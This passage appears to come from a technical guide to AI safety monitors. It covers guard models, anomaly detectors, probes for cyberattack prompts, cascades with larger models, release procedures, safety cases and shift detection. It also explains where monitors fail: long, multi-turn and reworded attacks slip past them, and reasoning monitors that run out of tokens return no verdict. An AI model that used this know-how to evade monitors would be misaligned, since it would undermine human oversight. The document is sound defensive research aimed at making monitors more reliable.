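For text, the best detector also depends on how the new data differ from the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared two approaches on 14 pairs of English datasets. Language-model probabilities were better than a classifier's confidence at detecting changes in background features, such as genre, but worse at detecting changes in the content that determines the label. Both generally failed on examples written to be difficult.

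The ensemble failed for a different reason. Its five guards gave highly correlated scores, so taking the highest was much like using one guard. Its published average was 37.1% on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 38.8% for the single guard, and 33.5% on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 32.0%.

All five guards started from the same pretrained model, which probably limited how much they could disagree. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models, which score the quality of a language model's replies, tended to share errors if they came from the same pretraining run and agreed much less if they came from different runs. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), 278 models differed only in the random choices made during pretraining. After the same fine-tuning, their accuracy on a generalisation test ranged from 7% to 50%. When the researchers took seven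 of these models and varied the random choices in fine-tuning instead, most gave much more consistent results. An ensemble of guards from different pretrained models might therefore work better, though it would need more development work and memory.

### False alarms on harmless novelty

A detector with a 1% false positive rate on familiar conversations may have a different rate on new kinds of harmless conversation. To test this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. The false positive rate rose to 10.9% with perplexity added, 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector added, and 97.8% with both.

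The guard with the Mahalanobis detector therefore flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili but only 1.8% of the insecure code, which shows that how unusual an input is can be a poor guide to whether it is unsafe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* makes a related objection to using such detectors as safety monitors for neural networks. It argues that tests should measure whether a monitor catches the network's errors, not whether it recognises unfamiliar inputs.

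Even a small share of new traffic can dominate the false alarms. If 2% of safe conversations were like the Swahili ones, the overall false positive rate would be

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 98.4% ≈ 3%

On the service with 10 million conversations a day used as an example earlier, this would add about 195,000 false alarms daily.

Instead of adding the detector, the operator could lower the guard's threshold and accept the same number of extra false alarms. The guard alone has a published average recall of 44.1% at a 2% false positive rate, and the guard with the Mahalanobis detector has 44.8% at 1%. If just over 1% of safe traffic resembled the Swahili conversations, the combined monitor's overall false positive rate would also reach 2%, and its advantage would almost disappear. This assumes that the guard would still raise few false alarms on Swahili at the lower threshold.

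Feng and colleagues propose adding harmless novelties to the reference data as developers discover them. When they added 20 safe Swahili conversations, the false positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%.

The formula for the distance may explain why so few examples had such a large effect. Suppose 40,000 safe conversations have a variance of only 0.01 in one direction of activation space, and Swahili conversations lie 10 units from the mean in that direction. This direction then contributes 10/√0.01, or 100, to their distance. Adding 20 examples at that position raises the variance to about 0.06, which reduces the contribution to about 41.

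By the same calculation, the 20 harmless examples would also make harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar if those lie in the same direction. The guard flagged none of the harmless Swahili conversations, but the study has no harmful Swahili test set, so it doesn't show whether the guard would catch harmful ones. A developer who adds harmless examples of a new language should also test harmful conversations in that language.

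### Anomaly detection without a guard

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes an anomaly detector, T3, as a safety monitor in its own right. T3 learns from about 40,000 safe prompts. It uses three models to turn each new prompt into lists of numbers, compares these with their nearest neighbours among the safe prompts, and measures how typical the pattern is.

T3's best results are much stronger than MOOD's. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, T3 caught 95% of the harmful cases with a false positive rate of 2.0%. But the safe cases came from T3's own reference datasets of instructions to an assistant, so a detector could score well just by distinguishing social media posts from instructions. A test with harmless posts from the same source as the offensive ones would show how much of the result depends on this.

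On OR-Bench, which contains safe prompts that look risky, T3's false positive rate at 95% recall was 22% to 25%, depending on the version, compared with 14.8% for LlamaGuard3-1B. T3 also had an AUROC near 0.5 when the researchers used people's preferred replies in HH-RLHF as safe examples and the rejected replies as harmful ones. Every other method they tried failed there too, since many of the preferred replies were themselves toxic, so the result reflects problems with the labels more than a weakness in T3.

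T3 did better on HILL, a jailbreak method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. It reached an AUROC of 0.98, so an attack that looks innocent to a person may still be detectable. Ganguly and colleagues accept that their approach fails when safe and harmful text overlap, and suggest combining it with a model that can reason about intent. Their evidence therefore gives little reason to replace a guard with an anomaly detector.

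### Whether more varied training data would work better

A developer could also train the guard on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the MOOD test sets to the training data and measuring recall on the others. Some kinds of failure resemble each other, which complicates the test. For example, training the Gemma 2 9B guard on hidden tool calls raised recall on false tool reports from 0.6% to 28.4%.

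To see whether variety helps beyond such resemblances, they compared two arrangements for each held-out kind. For the "union", they trained six guards, each with one of the other kinds added to its training data, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. For the "all-but-one", they trained a single guard with all six other kinds added. Both arrangements can benefit when one of the six kinds resembles the held-out one, but only the all-but-one guard learns from all six together. The results for Gemma 2 9B are below.

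| Held-out kind | Original guard | Union of six guards | All-but-one guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

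The all-but-one guard did much better than the union on scheming and hidden tool calls, but about the same or worse on most other kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but that developers should not rely on it alone.

The comparison puts variety at a disadvantage because the union is allowed more false positives. Each of its six guards may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one guard may flag only 1%. An all-but-one guard that matches the union despite this would probably do better than the union at an equal false positive rate.

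More varied training helped more than the anomaly detectors. On Gemma 2 9B, the all-but-one guard caught 51.8% of unfamiliar failures on average, against 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. Its average was higher on all six base models, by 3 to 17 points. Some of this advantage comes from similar test sets, and the varied training requires labelled examples of six other kinds of failure, which the detectors don't need. Even with this training, the guard missed almost all insecure code on most models, and its recall on controlling fell slightly on two of the Gemma models. The experiment used guards without anomaly detectors, so it doesn't show how much the detectors would add to a guard with broader training.

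### How far to follow the recommendation

The main reason to try a Mahalanobis detector is that it adds little computation. On five of the six base models, adding both detectors raised average recall on unfamiliar failures by 6 to 8.5 points. That gain is useful if a flag only adds a conversation to a review queue that has spare capacity.

The evidence is too weak to justify making such a detector a standard component. Researchers chose the seven kinds of failure tested, so the average gain is a poor guide to performance on other kinds, and the detectors did almost nothing for three of the seven. The only harmless novelty tested was a change of language, which is easy to recognise and to collect examples of. Live traffic also brings new professions, document formats and software tools, often several at once, and 20 examples may not be enough for each.

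Adding harmless examples also works only after someone has noticed the new kind of conversation and confirmed that it is harmless. A developer who expects Swahili speakers can prepare for them, but the first users of an unexpected kind will set off false alarms until a reviewer has read enough of their conversations. Before adopting a detector, a developer should collect several kinds of harmless conversation that are missing from the reference data, measure the false positive rate on each, and estimate how common each will be. The developer should then compare the combined system with the guard alone, setting the guard's threshold so that both produce the same total number of false alarms.

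## Preparing a monitor for live traffic

A monitor that does well on short test prompts may receive inputs a thousand times longer in production. Kramár and colleagues faced this problem when they built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for help with cyberattacks. Such prompts are hard to detect even when they are short, because security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers, and ordinary programming requests, which are far more common, also look somewhat similar. The probes read only the user's input, not the model's replies.

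### Separate sources for training, validation and testing

Developers use training data to fit a probe's weights, validation data to choose its threshold and pick the best of several versions, and test data to estimate how well it will work. Kramár and colleagues divided nine kinds of data as follows.

| Kind of data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
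| Harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless long inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks reworded by a language model | No | No | Yes |

The training set was small, with about 3,200 prompts, and only 41 of them were attacks over several turns.

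The sources differ even where the same kind of data appears in all three columns. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, while those for validation and testing came from another. All the ordinary test prompts involved coding, but none of the ordinary validation prompts did. If the validation and test prompts had come from one source, the test might not have revealed a threshold that worked on that source but failed elsewhere.

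An operator about to launch a monitor should still set the threshold on a recent sample of its own traffic, because a threshold chosen on chat may not suit code. Testing the monitor on data from a different source then gives some idea of how it will perform if the traffic changes.

The researchers made long inputs by adding public code repositories to short requests until the prompts approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They had to discard 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the requests inside them also appeared in the short-prompt training data. The published miss rates are consistent with a final test set of 231 long attacks. The test data may not have been kept fully separate, since the paper's list of sample sizes includes validation cases for several kinds of data that it elsewhere reserves for testing.

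### Why averaging fails on long inputs

A linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens. Ten consecutive tokens contain a harmful request and score 5 each, while the other 990 score −1. The average is

(10 × 5 − 990 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.94

With a threshold of 0, the probe lets the prompt through, even though the ten tokens on their own average 5.

Kramár and colleagues compared probes that combine the tokens in several other ways. Each probe first uses a small neural network to convert the activations at token j into a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. It then applies several "heads", each with its own fitted weights, so that different heads can respond to different signs of an attack.

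An attention probe takes a weighted average. The score from one head is

Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) · (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

where v·yⱼ is the token's score and exp(q·yⱼ) is its weight. The developer fits both q and v. If the ten harmful tokens in the example each get 55 times the weight of an ordinary token, the average rises from −0.94 to about 1.1, and the probe flags the prompt. But in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same ten tokens have only 0.06% of the total weight, and the score falls back to −0.996. Attention therefore delays the dilution without removing it.

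A MultiMax probe takes the highest-scoring token for each head and adds up the results:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

With a single head, the example scores 5 whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or 900,000. But one misleading token can set off a false alarm, and long prompts contain more misleading tokens. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.1% on a 1,000-token prompt and 59% on a 900,000-token one.

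The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It calculates an attention-weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

score = maxₜ [ Σ αⱼ·(v·yⱼ) / Σ αⱼ ], where each sum covers the ten tokens ending at t

Here αⱼ is the attention weight of token j. Ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 5 give a window average of 5, however long the prompt is. A single stray token that scores 5 among neighbours that score −1 gives an average of only −0.4 if the weights are equal, so the probe does not flag it. This method works only if signs of harm tend to appear close together and stray high scores do not.

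None of these designs has to reprocess the prompt for each new token. An attention probe, for example, can store one running average and one running total of the weights for each head, and update both.

### Missing long attacks and flagging long harmless inputs

The table shows how the designs performed on long inputs. The last column is a weighted average of the errors on all the test sets.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Overall error |
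|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

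The attention probe missed nearly all the long attacks, although its overall error was only slightly higher than the rolling-window probe's. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long inputs, so an operator could not have used it on long inputs. Its false positive rate on ordinary short prompts was just 1.12%, so testing on those alone would have shown little sign of the problem.

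Some of these failures may come from the threshold rather than the ranking of inputs. The attention probe flagged no harmless long inputs, so a lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the attacks it missed. An AUROC for long inputs would help settle the question, but Kramár and colleagues don't report one. Testers should plot scores against input length and, if the scores shift with length, try a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

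The researchers chose the rolling-window probe for their further experiments after comparing the designs on the test data, so its results there are slightly optimistic. It missed 7 of the 231 long attacks, and the exact 95% interval for its miss rate is 1.2% to 6.1%. Its advantage over prompted Flash on these attacks could therefore be due to chance.

Adding long inputs to the training data worked about as well as changing the probe's design, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training chips' memory, so the developer has to keep moving them in and out. This expense recurs with every refit. Training on long inputs may still be worthwhile for a team that rarely refits its probe and whose users often send long documents.

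Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The best had an overall error of 2.53% and resembled MultiMax. This probe was trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long inputs to score the candidates, so the probe's 4.76% miss rate on long attacks is weaker evidence that a design developed on short data will work on long data.

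A probe's design affected its test error more than its random starting point did. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, which lowered test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Replacing a typical linear probe with a typical example of the best design lowered test error from 6.4% to 2.5%. When the researchers resampled these runs, the rolling-window probe beat the linear probes every time but the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time.

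The new designs seem to help mainly when the inputs differ from the training data. On 12 public datasets where the training and test data came from the same source, an ordinary attention probe did about as well as any other design. An operator whose inputs are all short has little reason to prefer a rolling window.

Length was also the easiest shift to handle. The rolling-window probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than 40% of attacks that a language model had reworded. Prompted Flash missed about 14% and 21% respectively, but flagged twice as many harmless security questions. Kramár and colleagues accept that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

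### What a single error score hides

The overall error combines the separate error rates:

overall error = Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because attacks are rare and ordinary users should almost never trigger the monitor, while an occasional flag on a security question is acceptable. They used the same formula to set each probe's threshold.

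Even a useless monitor can have a low error by this measure. On a validation set with only ordinary prompts and short attacks, a probe that never flagged anything would have an error of 5/55, or 9.1%, compared with 91% for one that flagged everything.

The weights apply to rates, so how much a single missed attack counts depends on the base rate. For the service with 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them unsafe, one extra percentage point of false positives means about 100,000 more false alarms a day, and ten extra percentage points of misses means ten more missed attacks. These two changes count equally under the weights, so one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were unsafe, one missed attack would count as much as only 100 false alarms. An operator should do this calculation with its own base rate before using someone else's weights.

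Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1 and raised it to 5 because the probes were missing so many attacks. Their published results for both weights show how much the choice matters. The figures below are for the rolling-window probe.

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 0.88% | 2.64% |
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
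| Reworded attacks missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The overall error is three times lower under the original weights, even though the probe misses far more attacks. Under those weights, the attention probe and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro also have the same overall error, 0.94%, although the probe missed 92% of long attacks and Gemini missed 13%. Flash has the lowest overall error when misses have a weight of 5, but at least seven other monitors beat it when the weight is 1.

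Applying the published weights to the published error rates does not give the published overall errors, which is another reason to look at each rate separately. A tester can still use a weighted score to choose among thresholds. When deciding whether to release a monitor, it is safer to set a limit on each error rate and reject any monitor that exceeds a limit, even if its weighted score is good. Testers should fix the weights or limits before anyone sees the test results.

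### Referring uncertain cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with a prompted Gemini model in a cascade. The cascade passes prompts that the probe scores at τ₁ or below, immediately flags those at τ₂ or above, and sends the rest to Gemini to decide.

The cost per prompt is

cost of the probe + share of prompts referred × cost of the larger model

The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the cost of a cascade depends mainly on the share of prompts it refers to the larger model. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade with Flash can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That implies referring about 2% of all prompts, if the referred prompts are of average length. For the setting with the lowest error, the paper gives the referral rate as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

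A cascade can have a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone because the two make different mistakes. To understand how the thresholds are chosen, one can imagine sending every prompt to Flash at first, then letting the probe decide the prompts it scores highest or lowest, moving whichever prompts add the least error per Flash call saved. Some of these moves reduce the error because the probe is right on prompts that Flash gets wrong. Sending more prompts to Flash therefore makes the cascade worse past a certain point.

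Flash can only correct the cases it receives. If a probe confidently scores long attacks as safe, as the attention probe would, they never reach Flash. Testers should therefore measure how many attacks score below τ₁ in each kind of traffic, since the cascade will miss all of them.

The evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. Most of the settings have overlapping error bars, and the error bars measure different things. A probe's error bars show how much the result would vary with another 100 random starting points, while Flash's show the uncertainty from a limited number of test cases. Kramár and colleagues also plotted the results for different thresholds on the test data, though they argue that this does little harm because they varied only one setting.

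Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results as the second stage than the cheaper Flash at every level of cost, even though the comparison ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning. The researchers also tried eight other versions of the instructions, but none reduced both false positives and misses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which shares an author with the Gemini paper, recommends language models over probes for most classification tasks but lists efficiency as a reason to use a probe. Efficiency matters most when a monitor must read every prompt on a large service.

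For the Gemini probes, "production-ready" is a claim about offline tests and cost. The paper's description of the probes' performance as comparable to the language models' fits its results better than its claim elsewhere that a version of the rolling-window probe outperforms them all. In the main results, that version has an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash. The chosen probe has a false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts. With 10 million such prompts a day, it would raise 70,000 false alarms, far too many to block or review without a second stage.

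Google has since put misuse probes into Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment. They do not say which design Google uses or give error rates from live traffic. *Speculative Probing (2026)* calls MultiMax their "production-style probe", but this label is not evidence of how any probe performs in use.

### A month of live traffic at Anthropic

Anthropic has published figures from live traffic for a similar cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads the user's messages together with the model's reply and can stop the reply partway through.

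A linear probe scores the exchange as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model, scores the exchange too. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Unlike the Gemini cascade, this one never flags an exchange on the probe's score alone. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra compute but does not interrupt the user, so the first threshold can be low.

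The probe has its own protection against stray high scores. During training it averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time, and in use it keeps a moving average, which requires storing only one number. It also reads every layer of the model, and using fewer layers gave worse results. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer and list this as a limitation.

Combining a probe with a language model worked better than combining two language models, because the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the language model's than the two language models' scores were with each other. This may also explain why Feng and colleagues gained little from combining five guards built on the same pretrained model. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights for these combinations on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier, so the tuning probably made little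 difference.

The final system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic without acting on its verdicts. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The table compares this system with three other versions.

| System | Running cost (earlier design = 100) | Live queries refused |
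|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One language model reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two language models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

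The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers (2025)*, which measured how much the first system raised refusals in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is a net increase of about 19 conversations, which the paper describes as not statistically significant. Measured against the 0.073% for the earlier design in the table, the drop is about 32%. Two of the other systems refused slightly fewer queries than the final one, but the final system takes much less compute to run. The systems also guarded different models, so differences in traffic may explain part of any change.

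Thresholds set on public data gave only roughly the intended refusal rate on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chats. On live traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Both rates were of the right order of magnitude, but one was almost twice the other, so an operator with a strict limit on refusals needs to do its own shadow run.

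A low overall refusal rate can still mean a high rate for one group of users. In offline tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. If 1% of a service's queries concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals were among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would be a 5% rate for those queries. The results of a shadow run should therefore include refusal rates by subject and customer type as well as the overall rate.

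The 0.05% is the share of all queries refused, which is not quite a false positive rate because some refusals may be correct. Most refusals are probably false alarms if harmful requests are as rare as in the earlier examples, but the published figures do not include precision. They also omit recall on live traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges went unflagged. The evidence on missed attacks comes from paid testers, who made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

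The claim of being "production-ready" is therefore better supported here than in the Gemini study. The evidence includes the refusal rate and running cost measured on a month of real traffic, and a large separate test in which people tried to get past the system. The claim covers only one area of harm and the models and traffic that Anthropic tested.

A shadow run also doesn't measure the effects of the monitor's interventions. Gao cites a monitor for agents with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could make the agents less successful. After a shadow run, an operator can switch on refusals for a small share of users and compare their task completion rate with that of other users.

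The software around the monitor also needs testing. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in this software could let harmful requests through even when the classifier was sound. They recommend testing the whole system by sending known cases through the live service and checking that the reply stops. The operator has to repeat these checks whenever the watched model changes. This can be often because, as Duan points out, developers commonly compress or fine-tune models.

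## Deciding on release and watching for shift afterwards

After offline testing, an operator has to decide whether to switch the monitor on, and later whether it still works. The procedure below adapts the rubric that Breck and colleagues wrote for machine-learning systems at Google. The rubric has 28 tests, seven each on data, the model, infrastructure and live monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the result, and a full point for automating it. The score is the lowest of the four totals, so a team with seven points for its model and none for infrastructure scores zero. The rubric describes a system with that score as "more of a research project than a productionized system".

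The score depends on which tests a team runs, not on how well the system does on them, so a monitor with poor recall could score highly. The operator therefore also needs to set a limit for each step before starting. The limits below are only illustrative.

| Step | What the operator measures | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline tests by slice | Recall and false positive rate for each language, input length, customer type and kind of harm | Recall of at least 80% in every slice |
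| 2. Silent run | Flags a day on live traffic, in total and by slice | No more flags than reviewers can read |
| 3. Delay and failure to answer | The slowest 1% of verdicts, and the share of inputs with no valid verdict | 200 milliseconds, and 0.1% of safe and 1% of unsafe inputs |
| 4. Review of unflagged traffic | Harm that the monitor missed | No kind of harm missing from the offline tests |
| 5. Staged launch | Completed tasks and complaints, with and without the monitor | No measurable loss at 1%, then 10%, of users |
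| 6. Rollback rule | The same quantities after launch | Return to the previous version if flags double for an hour |

### From offline tests to a full launch

A slice is a part of the test data that might behave differently from the rest. Breck and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy rises by 1% overall but falls by 50% in one country. They suggest limiting both the error in each slice and how much that error may rise from one version to the next. An operator who checks many small slices should expect some to fail by chance. If a slice fails, the operator should collect more cases for it before deciding, rather than drop it.

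A silent run (a shadow deployment like the one Anthropic ran for a month) should cover at least a full week, because weekday and weekend users may differ.

The operator can also use the silent run to check that the monitor receives the same input in production as in testing. Breck and colleagues call this kind of mismatch training/serving skew, and consider the check for it perhaps the most important of their 28 checks and the one that teams least often carry out. The operator can log a sample of live conversations, score them again with the offline software and compare the two sets of scores, which should be identical.

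Test software can have the same fault. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes software that cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. One set of 300 test prompts hid harmful passages in texts of 2,152 to 6,098 characters. For 200 of these prompts, the classifiers received only the harmless text around the passage.

How quickly a monitor must raise a flag depends on what the flag is for. A monitor that stops replies has to work in milliseconds, while one for long training runs can take longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising in its training and evaluation runs. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. An agent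 could therefore continue for about an hour after the concern arises. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

Reviewers also need to read some unflagged conversations, because these contain any harm the monitor missed. When harm is rare, a random sample large enough to measure recall is impractical, so reviewers should mostly read conversations that score just below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 conversations a day fall in that band, and reviewers read 500 and find two unsafe ones. The best estimate is 40 missed cases a day in the band, with an exact 95% interval of about 5 to 144. This review can reveal kinds of harm that the operator had not considered, but it misses unsafe conversations with very low scores. Reviewers should also read a few very low-scoring conversations and any that users report.

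In a staged launch, the operator first switches the monitor on for a small share of users and increases the share as long as the results stay within the limits. Breck and colleagues recommend running the old and new versions side by side during this period. They also advise teams to practise rolling back under normal conditions, because they won't have time to learn how in an emergency. Rolling back should restore the last version that worked. A first release has no such version, so the operator needs another fallback, such as human review or switching off the feature the monitor protects.

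The early stages of a release can reveal failures that offline tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole action sequences before restoring limited access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) formalises the stages, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external use.

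### Monitors that run out of tokens

A monitor can fail without producing an error message. Some prompted monitors use a reasoning model, which writes hidden reasoning before its answer. Operators often cap the number of tokens a model may write, and the hidden reasoning counts towards the cap. If the reasoning uses up all the tokens, the model returns an empty reply. Software that expects a score may then fill in a default. If that default means "safe", the conversation passes unchecked.

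Leong asked three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. With a cap of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score. With a cap of 500, they returned valid scores for 99% to 100% of prompts and separated harmful from harmless perfectly.

Intermediate caps are more dangerous because the failure is easier to overlook. For o3, Leong fitted the curve

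share of valid answers = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀)))

where T is the cap, T₅₀ is the cap at which half the answers are valid, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. T₅₀ was 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 for harmful prompts with machine-generated text added to the end. At a cap of 80 tokens, the curve gives valid answers for 99.7% of the harmless prompts, but Leong measured only 13% for the harmful ones. On a service where 1 conversation in 100,000 is unsafe, the overall failure rate would be about 0.3%, and an operator who looked only at that figure would not notice that the monitor was failing to score most of the harm.

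Leong tested only o3 at these intermediate caps. The harmful prompts differed from the harmless ones in length as well as content, so long harmless questions might also need a higher cap. Either way, operators should count empty replies as failures, measure them separately on unsafe test cases and send the affected conversations to another monitor or a reviewer.

### The safety case

A safety case brings together the evidence from these steps. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. The writer of a safety case states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each.

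For the chat service with 10 million conversations a day, the main claim might be that no more than ten unsafe conversations a day pass unflagged. The argument could rest on three supporting claims:

- About 100 unsafe conversations occur each day. The evidence is a forecast of the base rate.
- The monitor flags 90% of those it scores. The evidence is a test on labelled cases that resemble the live ones.
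- It scores all of them. The evidence is the rate of failure to answer on unsafe cases.

Setting out the argument this way shows what would invalidate it. A single false claim is enough, however strong the evidence for the others. If the number of unsafe conversations rises to 300 a day, 30 will pass even if recall stays the same. If the monitor gives no verdict on 5% of unsafe conversations and the service lets them through, 14 or 15 of the original 100 will pass.

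In September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for training its most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks, should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

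A Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines for training AI safely in more detail. The technical part covers training the model to behave well, containing it in isolated environments, and monitoring it. Monitors should have high recall on known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a set deadline. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

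The dissenting report and the pause plan would also suit the release of a monitor. The recall requirement covers only known kinds of misbehaviour, which is as much as a test on labelled cases can support. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at the time, so they show what the company intends its safety cases to contain but don't establish that any particular case is sound.

### Detecting shift without labels

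After launch, labels arrive slowly or not at all, but the operator can still check whether the inputs have changed. A two-sample test compares a reference sample with a recent one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which operators can apply to the monitor's scores, uses the statistic

D = maxₓ |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.2, but only 70% of the latest 100 scores are, D is at least 0.25. To set an alarm level, the operator runs the test repeatedly on traffic known to be unchanged and picks a value that D rarely exceeds.

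The operator can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The operator labels the old inputs 0 and the new ones 1, trains the classifier on half of them and measures AUROC on the other half. A value near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. A high value means the inputs have changed, and the operator can see how by examining the ones the classifier most confidently identifies as new.

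Testing the classifier on held-out cases is essential. As a check, Leong randomly split one unchanged set of prompts in two and trained a classifier on 768 activations per prompt to tell the halves apart. It was right on 94% of its training cases, but its AUROC on held-out cases was 0.53. With so many activations and only a few hundred prompts, it had memorised random differences between the halves.

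Both methods detect changes in the inputs, and these changes may not affect recall. If a company adds a recipe assistant to its chat service, thousands of harmless cooking questions could set off an alarm while recall stays the same. Recall can also fall without setting off an alarm. If all 100 of the daily unsafe conversations switch to a technique that the monitor misses, recall falls to zero, but only 1 conversation in 100,000 has changed.

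No practical test would detect such a small change. In Leong's simulations, a KS test on the last 100 scores needed 20% of the traffic to change before it raised an alarm at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, needed 4% and took about 930 inputs. An alarm is therefore a reason to label some of the new inputs, but the absence of one provides almost no information about recall.

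### Delays and false alarms in practice

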